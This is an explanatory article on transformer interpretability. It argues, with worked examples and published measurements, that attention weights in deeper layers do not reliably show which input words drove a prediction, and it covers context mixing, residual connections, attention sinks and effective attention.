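# Attention weights, context mixing and relevance propagation in transformers

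## How a transformer combines words, and what an importance score claims

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or patches of an image), holds a list of numbers for each, and updates the lists over a series of layers. The list for one position in the sequence after a given layer is its hidden vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models and many image classifiers now use some form of it. Its central operation is attention, in which each position receives a weighted mix of content from other positions. The weights are positive and add up to one, and anyone with access to the model can display them as a coloured map over the input.

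Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and many people have since read attention weights as showing which words mattered. Whether that reading is correct depends on what the weights multiply and on what it means for a word to matter.

### One position through one layer

When a transformer reads the review "the film was not good", a lookup table turns the token "good" into a vector of fixed length $d$, called its embedding. In the original transformer, $d$ was 512. That design also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that the model has information about word order. The sum of the two vectors is the hidden vector $h_i$ that enters the first layer, where $i$ is the token's position.

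Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The formulas below mostly follow the Llama family of language models, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set them out. The layer starts with normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard length:

$$\tilde h_i = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

(The 2017 design used a variant that also subtracts the mean, and it normalized after each block instead of before.) Three learned matrices then produce a query, a key and a value vector:

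$$q_i=\tilde h_i W_Q,\qquad k_i=\tilde h_i W_K,\qquad v_i=\tilde h_i W_V$$

The model takes the dot product of the query at "good" with the key at every position, and a softmax function converts the resulting scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length, which would push the softmax into a range where its gradients are extremely small. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is thus the share with which position $i$ draws on the value vector of position $j$, and the result at position $i$ is a weighted sum:

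$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad\text{or, for all positions at once,}\qquad O = AV$$

Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and so its weight to zero. In such a model, "good" can draw only on itself and the four words before it. Encoders such as BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) have no such mask, so every position can draw on the whole input.

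A layer runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own matrices. These are its heads. The model joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, $W_O$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the same computation as a sum over heads and positions, which is often easier to work with:

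$$\mathrm{Attn}_i=\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_j a_{ij}\,\tilde h_j\,W_V W_O$$

where $W_O$ now stands for the slice that belongs to each head. The smaller version of BERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so one input yields 144 separate attention matrices. Anyone who shows a single attention map has already picked one of them or averaged several.

The model does not replace the old vector with the attention output. It adds the two, $h_i' = h_i+\mathrm{Attn}_i$, and this residual connection carries the position's earlier content forward. After another normalization comes the feed-forward block, whose output the model adds in the same way. In the original version this block consists of two linear maps with a cut-off at zero between them:

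$$h_i''=h_i'+\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde h_i'),\qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

Llama models use a gated function in place of the cut-off. With either function, the block processes each position separately, as do normalization and the residual addition. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information from "not" in the vector for "good" at the end of a layer came through attention in that layer or an earlier one. Context mixing is the gradual process by which hidden vectors come to carry information from several input tokens. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) calls it the fundamental property of the architecture.

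Some recent models replace softmax attention in some of their layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of these hybrids, which combine softmax attention with other mechanisms. One such mechanism, linear attention, combines the earlier context into a running state instead of keeping a separate entry for each past token. A linear attention layer therefore has no matrix of softmax weights, so a method that starts from that matrix can't be applied there.

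### The readout position

After the last layer, the model has one hidden vector per position, but it usually bases its prediction on only one of them. BERT places a special classification token in front of every input, and a small classifier computes class probabilities from that token's final hidden vector $c$ as $\mathrm{softmax}(cW^\top)$. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the same method to images. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and puts a learned classification token at the front. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patch tokens plus the classification token.

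Models that generate text use the last position instead. They normalize the final hidden vector at that position and multiply it by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

The choice of readout position affects what an explanation has to trace. A classification token enters the first layer with the same embedding for every input, so everything that distinguishes one review from another must reach it through attention. In a text generator, the last position holds a token from the text, whose own content also travels upward through the residual connections. The prediction does not depend on the other final vectors, so a word can leave a clear trace in the last layer and still contribute nothing to the output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites evidence that other positions and intermediate layers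 hold useful information that is missing from the classification vector.

### What an attribution claims

An attribution gives each input token a score for its influence on one chosen output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) formally defines the model as a function $f$ from an input to a single number, typically the logit of one class, and the attribution as a list of numbers that distributes credit for that value among the parts of the input.

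An importance score applies to one chosen output, so the right importance map for the same model and picture depends on the class being explained. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined an image classifier that found both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their importance maps showed that the model recognised only the white sheep as sheep and took the black one for a cow. Attention weights do not depend on the class being explained, because the model computes them once, before anyone chooses a class. For a text generator, every new token is a separate output with its own attribution.

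A score also needs a point of comparison. The influence of "not" could be measured against a gap in the sentence, a blank token, or an average word. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is probably error, and some arises because the methods measure different things.

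Three questions in particular tend to run together when people speak of the words that mattered:

- Where did the model attend? The attention weights answer this, for one head in one layer at a time.
- What information reached the output? This concerns the whole route from the embeddings to the readout vector. Attention in later layers runs between vectors that are already mixtures of several words, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, point out, so a weight on a position there need not be a weight on the word that stands at it.
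- What would change without the word? Only a run of the model on an altered input settles this.

The answers can differ within a single sentence. In "a dreadful, awful film", both adjectives may well reach the readout vector. But the model might still classify the review as negative with either adjective removed, because the other is enough. Removing one word at a time would then suggest that neither matters.

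### Gradients, leave-one-out scores and the deletion test

The cheapest way to estimate influence is the gradient. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ lists how fast the output changes as each number in that embedding changes, and one backward pass through the network delivers it for all tokens at once. To get a single score per token, researchers take the length of this vector, which measures sensitivity, or its dot product with the embedding itself:

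$$\text{Gradient×Input}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear function without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the output. But a transformer is far from linear, and a gradient describes only infinitesimal changes. Ferrando and colleagues list saturation among the known problems. For example, the function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ has a gradient of zero at $x=3$, although setting $x$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

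The leave-one-out score makes the larger change directly. It is the difference $f(x)-f(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$. It requires one extra run of the model per token and can miss words whose effects are redundant, as the two adjectives above showed. Removing a token also produces odd sentences, possibly unlike anything in the training data, so many implementations replace the token with a neutral one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on this choice and that comparisons should hold it fixed.

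Leave-one-out scores are a form of attribution, while the deletion test evaluates attributions produced by any method. The tester removes tokens or pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how the output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability of the class against the fraction of the image removed and measure the area under the curve. A steep early drop leaves a small area, which counts in the method's favour. In their companion test, insertion, they add pixels in ranked order to a blurred image, and an early rise in the probability is the better result.

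Work on text often uses a related pair of measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain. A good ranking therefore has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how removing attention layers from a model affects explanations, computes both for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens.

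Deletion can introduce its own artefacts. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They tried deleting small regions by blurring them, but a good classifier could often fill in what was missing, so they used a constant colour instead.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to arrive at its prediction. People asked whether an explanation looks right can judge only its plausibility, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation.

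An explanation can easily be faithful to the model without looking plausible to people, or plausible without being faithful. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, or a car by the road. A faithful map would then mark the grass or the road, and would score lower in any test that compares it with an outline of the animal or the car. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached that answer. The risk is greater where an explanation carries legal weight, as in their example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

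Deletion tests avoid human opinion, but they do not measure faithfulness directly. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, they rely on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and it fails for "dreadful, awful". They expect no method to be faithful on every input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

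Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran this kind of test on attention weights. Their main models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and had a single attention layer on top. For one film review that the model rated negative, the researchers constructed a second set of weights that shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. They also measured how well the ranking by attention matched the ranking by leave-one-out scores, on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 a perfect match. The average was about 0.3 on film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 on a set of newsgroup posts.

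They then replaced the recurrent network, whose vectors already included information from neighbouring words, with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Each vector under the attention layer then came from exactly one word, and agreement with leave-one-out scores rose by roughly 0.375 on average.

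## Why a deep attention weight does not point to an input word

In Jain and Wallace's experiment, attention weights agreed better with leave-one-out scores once each vector under the attention layer came from exactly one word. A transformer meets that condition only in its first layer, where the value vectors come straight from the embeddings. In every later layer they come from hidden vectors that earlier attention has already changed. The argument against reading a deep attention map as a map of words has two premises and a conclusion:

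1. An attention weight connects positions, whatever vectors they hold at that layer.
2. After the first layer, the vector at a position is usually a mixture of several input words.
3. So a weight on a position in a later layer is a weight on a mixture, and need not be a weight on the word that began there.

The first premise follows from the definition of attention, but the second is a matter of degree. A vector that was 99 per cent "good" and 1 per cent "not" would also be a mixture, but treating it as "good" would do little harm. The argument's strength therefore depends on how strongly a given model mixes information from different words, and published measurements of this differ widely.

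Many tools label both ends of an attention weight with words, whatever the layer. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea behind this practice the token continuity assumption. Someone who makes this assumption can conclude from a large weight between the positions of "Labradoodle" and "dog" that an attention head has captured the relation between the two words. The researchers traced hidden vectors through the layers and found that the vectors had moved far from their original embeddings by mid-depth. Yet the attention maps still looked linguistically structured, even after the researchers shuffled the embeddings or swapped positions. The paper gives no figures for these results, so they are a reason for caution rather than a measurement.

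Brunner and colleagues point out that adding up attention over layers relies on the same assumption, since one position may hold a different mixture in each layer. *AttnTrace* (2025), which looks for the texts in a prompt that led to a given answer, still describes the average attention from the answer to an input token, over all heads and layers, as a measure of that token's overall contribution.

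### A two-layer example

Consider a model with three positions: "not", "good" and a readout position from which a classifier takes its decision. It has two layers with one attention head each. To keep the arithmetic visible, it has no residual connections, normalization or feed-forward blocks, and the value vectors are simply the hidden vectors. (A real softmax never produces an exact zero or one, so these weights are rounded.)

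In layer 1, "not" and the readout each draw only on themselves. The position of "good" takes 0.8 of its new vector from "not" and 0.2 from itself. In layer 2, the readout puts a weight of 0.1 on the position of "not" and 0.9 on the position of "good":

$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a^{(2)}_{\text{readout}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone who looks at the layer-2 weights alone would credit "good" with 0.9 of the decision. But after layer 1 the vector at that position is

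$$h^{(1)}_{\text{good}}=0.8\,x_{\text{not}}+0.2\,x_{\text{good}}$$

and the vector that the classifier receives is

$$h^{(2)}_{\text{readout}}=0.1\,x_{\text{not}}+0.9\,(0.8\,x_{\text{not}}+0.2\,x_{\text{good}})=0.82\,x_{\text{not}}+0.18\,x_{\text{good}}$$

The traced shares are 0.82 for "not" and 0.18 for "good", so the layer-2 map ranks the two words in the wrong order. A developer reading that map might suspect that the model had overlooked the negation, even though most of what reached the classifier came from "not".

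Adding up the routes gives the same result. Content from "not" reaches the readout directly, with weight 0.1, and through the position of "good", with weight 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for a total of 0.82. Content from "good" has only one route, with weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) give the general rule in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, which is to multiply the weights along each route and then add the products for routes that start at the same token.

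Averaging the readout's weights across layers does not correct the error. In layer 1 the readout puts no weight on either word, so the two-layer average is 0.05 for "not" and 0.45 for "good", which still favours the wrong word nine to one. The average leaves out the layer-1 attention row for "good", which describes how the representation at that position was formed.

If "good" takes a share $m$ of its vector from "not" in layer 1, the final shares are $0.1+0.9m$ for "not" and $0.9(1-m)$ for "good", which are equal at $m=4/9$. The layer-2 weights are the same for every value of $m$. They overstate the lead of "good" but still rank the words correctly when $m$ is below about 44 per cent, and they rank the words wrongly when it is higher.

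Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline*, a study of how data moves through calls to language models, that a small change to a token can affect a later position only if a chain of attention weights connects the two. The proof, which they checked by computer, covers models in which only attention moves information between positions, so it excludes hybrids that replace some attention layers with another mechanism.

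In a text generator, the mask also limits each position's vector to content from its own token and earlier ones. In "the film was not good", the vector for "not" contains nothing from "good", and the vector for the first "the" contains only content from that token.

### How strongly BERT mixes its input

Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT with a method they named Hidden Token Attribution. It takes the gradient of a hidden vector instead of the model's output, so it requires no prediction task and applies at any layer. The contribution of input token $i$ to the hidden vector at position $j$ after layer $l$ is

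$$c^{\,l}_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial h^{l}_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial h^{l}_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

The numerator measures how sensitive the hidden vector is to small changes in one token's embedding. The denominator adds up this sensitivity over all tokens, so the contributions to one hidden vector sum to one. The researchers applied this measure to the pre-trained 12-layer BERT, using 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens per pair.

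After the first layer, a token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent. It fell at every layer, to 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after layer 12. By this measure, about nine tenths of a typical final vector's sensitivity is to other tokens. The original token still contributes far more than the average one, since an even split among 58 tokens would give each of them 1.7 per cent.

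The input token at a position usually remains the largest single contributor to the vector there. This was true at every position in the first three layers, but another token contributed more at 18 per cent of positions by layer 6 and at 30 per cent in the last two layers. At those positions, the usual word label names a token that is not the largest contributor. In the deeper layers, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept a larger share of their own vectors than determiners, prepositions and pronouns did.

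Most of the mixing was local. At every depth, the nearest neighbours contributed the most on average, though tokens more than ten places away gained influence in the later layers. For example, the vector for "strategy" included content from the preceding word, "growth". In a long document, a deep attention map may therefore still point to roughly the right passage but to the wrong word within it. An approximate location isn't enough to tell "not" from "good" in "not good", because the two words are adjacent.

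BERT's classification token is an exception, which is awkward because classifiers base their predictions on its vector. Most of the context in that vector came from the middle of the input, around the marker that separates the two sentences. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which included predicting whether one sentence follows another.

### Measurements on newer models

These results come from older models. Current language models are much larger than BERT, generate text from left to right, and normalize at a different point in each layer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure related quantities but do not report a token's share in its own vector, so they provide no modern equivalent of the 10.7 per cent figure. They do provide some evidence about where in the network mixing takes place.

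Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the length of each layer's output with that of the vector the model adds it to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the network, most sharply for attention. They also skipped one layer at a time for the early part of a text and recorded what changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those positions, except for some layers at the very top. Most of the main results come from ten mathematics problems, but the pattern recurs in other Llama and Qwen models. It suggests that most movement of content between positions happens in the first half of the network, so attention in the second half operates on vectors that already mix content from different positions.

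Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, place the change earlier. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, they describe broad mixing in roughly the first fifth of the layers. In the middle layers, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which limits mixing. In the last 15 per cent or so, attention becomes more local and selective. A baseline model in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) showed the same three phases. The mixing score is the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many positions. It therefore describes each layer's weights separately and does not measure what the positions already contain.

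*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the last token's hidden vector holds as the text before it grows. The amount levelled off sooner in shallow layers than in deep ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that shallow layers cover a narrow context and deeper layers a broader one, which matches the trend in BERT, although the method is quite different.

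### The original word can usually be recovered

One objection to the second premise comes from Brunner and colleagues' own data. If hidden vectors were thoroughly mixed, it should be hard to tell which word each one started from. They tested this by training a linear map to turn a hidden vector back into its input embedding. They then found the closest match among the tokens of the same input, and called the proportion of correct matches the token identifiability rate.

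The share of tokens identified correctly declined with depth but stayed high. It was above 82 per cent at layer 6 and still 93 per cent after layer 12, where guessing would have been right less than 2 per cent of the time. Comparing the vectors directly with the embeddings, which required no training, also worked well up to layer 4. The way the vectors encoded identity did change with depth, however. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 per cent of tokens in layers 11 and 12.

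A token can be identified from its final vector 93 per cent of the time, even though it contributes a median of only 10.7 per cent to that vector. Both can be true because identification requires only a consistent trace of the word, however small. Suppose that "not", "good" and "very" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that "good" takes 0.8 of its layer-1 vector from the word before it. Its vector becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0) in "not good" and (0, 0.2, 0.8) in "very good". Checking whether the second number is 0.2 is enough to identify "good" in both phrases. A sentiment classifier, however, can depend on the first number, which is 0.8 in "not good" and 0 in "very good". BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, more than enough to hold both a word's identity and decisive content from its neighbours.

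Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) give a stronger version of this reply in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that in a standard text generator, two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist only for parameter values that random initialization and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same vector. Finally, they rebuilt 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's hidden vectors at all positions of one layer.

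Being able to recover a word from the vector at its position does not justify reading an attention weight on that position as a weight on the word. If the last vector determines the entire prompt, it identifies the first word as surely as the last, yet nobody would read an attention weight on the last position as a weight on the first word. Identifiability shows that information about a word survives in the vector, but not which word's information dominates it or which part of it later layers use. Brunner and colleagues recognized this gap, which is why they also measured contributions.

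In larger models, recovery is also less uniform than the 93 per cent suggests. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that word identity was strongly encoded in early layers and less accessible to probes in later ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then regained some accuracy. Its test was harder than the one on BERT because the probe had to pick the token from the whole vocabulary instead of from the tokens in one input.

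At some positions, the token's identity fades quickly. Language models often split a word into arbitrary pieces. Llama-2-7b, for example, divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the current token and its neighbours from a hidden vector. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens fell steeply within the early layers, while other tokens showed no such drop. They suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole, so that the last position of "Star Wars" represents the film series. They tested only two Llama models. If they are right, a deep attention weight on "astern" is best read as a weight on "northeastern", and one on "Wars" as a weight on the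 full title.

### Residual connections and the size of each step

The other objection is that each layer mixes much less than its attention weights suggest. The two-layer example has no residual connections, whereas a real transformer adds the attention output to the vector already at the position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the difference this makes. They split the output of an attention block at one position exactly into two vectors, apart from a constant term. One vector, $u_{\text{context}}$, contains everything that attention brought in from other positions. The other, $u_{\text{own}}$, contains what came from the position itself, through the residual connection and through its attention to itself. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

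$$r=\frac{\lVert u_{\text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert u_{\text{context}}\rVert+\lVert u_{\text{own}}\rVert}$$

On 992 Wikipedia passages, the average ratio depended enormously on how much of the block the calculation included:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The above and the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
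| The above and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection accounts for most of the fall. If the attention output were as long as the vector it is added to, the ratio would be near 50 per cent. The ratio is far lower because the attention output is short, partly because the value and output matrices tend to shrink the vectors they multiply. Normalization then reduces the ratio a little more, since its learned scaling favours the position's own content. This last step applies only to models that normalize after the addition, such as BERT.

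Individual ratios in BERT-base varied widely around the average, from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent. Smaller models mixed more per block (37 per cent in BERT-tiny), and BERT-large mixed less (15 per cent). In the middle and later layers, the ratios were 19 to 30 per cent at positions where BERT has to predict a masked word, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall. This is to be expected, because the model can only use the context to predict that word.

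Kobayashi and colleagues see their result as consistent with the high identifiability rates, because the original word should remain easy to identify if each block adds only a little context. Their ratio also weakens the example. If "good" took only 0.19 of its vector from "not" in layer 1, the shares at the readout would be 0.27 for "not" and 0.73 for "good", and ranking the two words by raw weight would give the correct order.

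But 19 per cent is the figure for a single block, and BERT has twelve. If each block kept 81 per cent of what a position already held, the original token's share would be about 53 per cent after three blocks, 28 per cent after six and 8 per cent after twelve. The calculation is rough because it treats lengths as shares and ignores both the feed-forward blocks and any content that returns to its original position, but it shows how a little mixing in each block can add up to the heavy mixing that Brunner and colleagues found in the last layer.

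It can't explain their result for the first layer, where they put the token's own contribution at 30.6 per cent. The gap may arise partly because Hidden Token Attribution adds up the sensitivities to all other tokens one by one, while the mixing ratio first combines the other tokens' vectors, which can partly cancel, and then takes the length of the result. Suppose that a position's own content has length 1 and that fifty other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.05 in a random direction. The fifty lengths add up to 2.5, which leaves the token itself with a share of 29 per cent. But the sum of the same fifty vectors has a length of only about 0.35, which gives a mixing ratio of 26 per cent. Kobayashi and colleagues also criticize the gradient measure because it records how sensitive a hidden vector is to an input but leaves out the size of that input.

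A more direct check is to measure how much of a text's influence arrives in one step. In the example, the direct route carries 0.1 of the 0.82 that reaches the readout from "not", or about 12 per cent. Xu and colleagues examined the corresponding share in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. They studied pieces of text that a program had inserted into a prompt, such as a user's question or a retrieved document. The direct route from a piece to the positions that produce the output carried a median of 71 per cent of the effect of removing that piece. Adding two-step routes did not improve their predictions of which pieces the model had used. Direct attention may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a model drew on a whole document. It is probably a poorer guide to single words, because much of the mixing between neighbouring words happens inside the document, and measurements of whole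 documents do not show it.

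## What an attention weight omits even within one layer

If a transformer had only one layer, every value vector would come from exactly one word, so context mixing, which put "good" ahead of "not" in the two-layer example, could not mislead anyone. The attention weights would still be an unreliable guide to which words mattered, because a weight leaves out the vector it multiplies, different weights can produce the same output, and the weights stay the same whichever output someone wants to explain. A method that corrects one of these faults may not correct the others or account for context mixing.

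### The vector behind the weight

Each token $j$ adds a term $a_{ij}f(h_j)$ to a head's output at position $i$, where $f(h_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a term of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 2 adds a term of length 0.2. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the length of the whole term, $\lVert a_{ij}f(h_j)\rVert$.

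They applied it to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths was 22 per cent of the mean. In one second-layer head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

The difference matters most for BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each text segment. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that this token receives remarkably large weights, but that changing those weights does not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. They suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to add nothing when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of vector length support this idea. They found a rank correlation between weight and vector length of −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops,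 but only −0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors therefore tend to cancel large weights at the tokens that stand out most on an attention map.

Common words also contribute less than their weights suggest. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, the norms also matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

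The length of a token's contribution does not measure its direction. If three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two cancel and the output equals the third, even though it is the shortest.

### Attention sinks in language models

A token that receives an outsized weight is called an attention sink. In models that generate text, it is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to this marker. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average and 83 per cent in one layer.

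Many attention heads give the first token a large weight, an effect called an attention sink, and the token's meaning has little to do with it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, 99 per cent of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3 on natural text, and 91 per cent did so on random tokens. Softmax is at least part of the cause. It forces the weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. When the researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this constraint, no sinks appeared.

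Sinks usually have short value vectors, as BERT's separator does. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and found that the first token's value vector was typically three to ten times shorter than others in the same head. It also pointed slightly away from them, so it subtracted a little from what they added.

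This shrinks a sink's contribution but does not always make it negligible. Suppose the usual vector length is 1, and the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1. Its term then has a length of 0.08, against at most 0.2 for all the other tokens together. If its vector were a third of the usual length, its term would have a length of 0.27, more than all the others combined. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Checking the vector's length is therefore safer than deleting the first token from every map.

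A weight on a sink also acts indirectly by leaving less weight for every other token. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change disturbed the other hidden vectors much more when they removed the beginning marker. They conclude that sinks protect deep models from excessive mixing, and that models need them to learn from long texts. Sun and colleagues, however, suppressed sinks without making their models worse at language modelling, so sinks are probably one solution among several. They also found that the sink's hidden vector is nearly constant and works more like a fixed parameter than like content from the prompt.

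Adding a dedicated sink for surplus weight has not fully solved the problem. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learnable sink that absorbed much of the weight in some heads. In others, the first token remained the main sink, and the developers left the learnable sink out of their final design.

Heads can also be idle without an attention sink. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 language models. On average, they could set the output of more than 12 per cent of heads to zero and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within about one percentage point of the original. In most models, the length of a head's output vector was the best indicator. Looking only for large weights on the first token missed idle heads that made up more than 7 per cent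 of all heads. A head may spread its attention over many words in a plausible pattern and still add almost nothing, because all the vectors it draws on are short.

### Different weights, same output

If three tokens have the scalar values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) both give an output of 2. Any weights of the form $(0.2+t,\;0.6-2t,\;0.2+t)$ give the same output, so the weight on the middle token could be anything between 0 and 1.

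Norm-based analysis doesn't remove the ambiguity. With the first set of weights, the three terms are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6, so the middle token contributes most. With the second set, they are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the last token contributes most.

Brunner and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in transformer heads whenever the text is sufficiently long. Let the rows of a matrix $T$ be the transformed vectors $f(h_j)$ of all $n$ tokens, so that the head's output is $AT$. Every row has passed through a value vector of only $d_v$ numbers, so at most $d_v$ rows can be linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are combinations of others, and there are non-zero vectors $\tilde a$ with $\tilde aT=0$. These vectors make up the null space of $T$, which has at least $n-d_v$ dimensions. Adding one of them to a row of attention weights $a$ leaves the output as it was:

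$$(a+\tilde a)\,T=aT$$

The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero, which removes at most one dimension. The new weights must also stay positive. Softmax weights are all above zero, so adding a small enough multiple of $\tilde a$ keeps them positive. BERT's heads have $d_v=64$, so for a text of 128 tokens, a row of weights can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output. For a text of 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 such directions.

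As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that lies in the null space. They call the remainder effective attention:

$$a^{\perp}=a-\mathrm{Projection}_{\text{null space}}(a)$$

In the example, both sets of weights reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which again gives an output of 2. In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on the separator token that raw attention has in the middle layers, which fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there.

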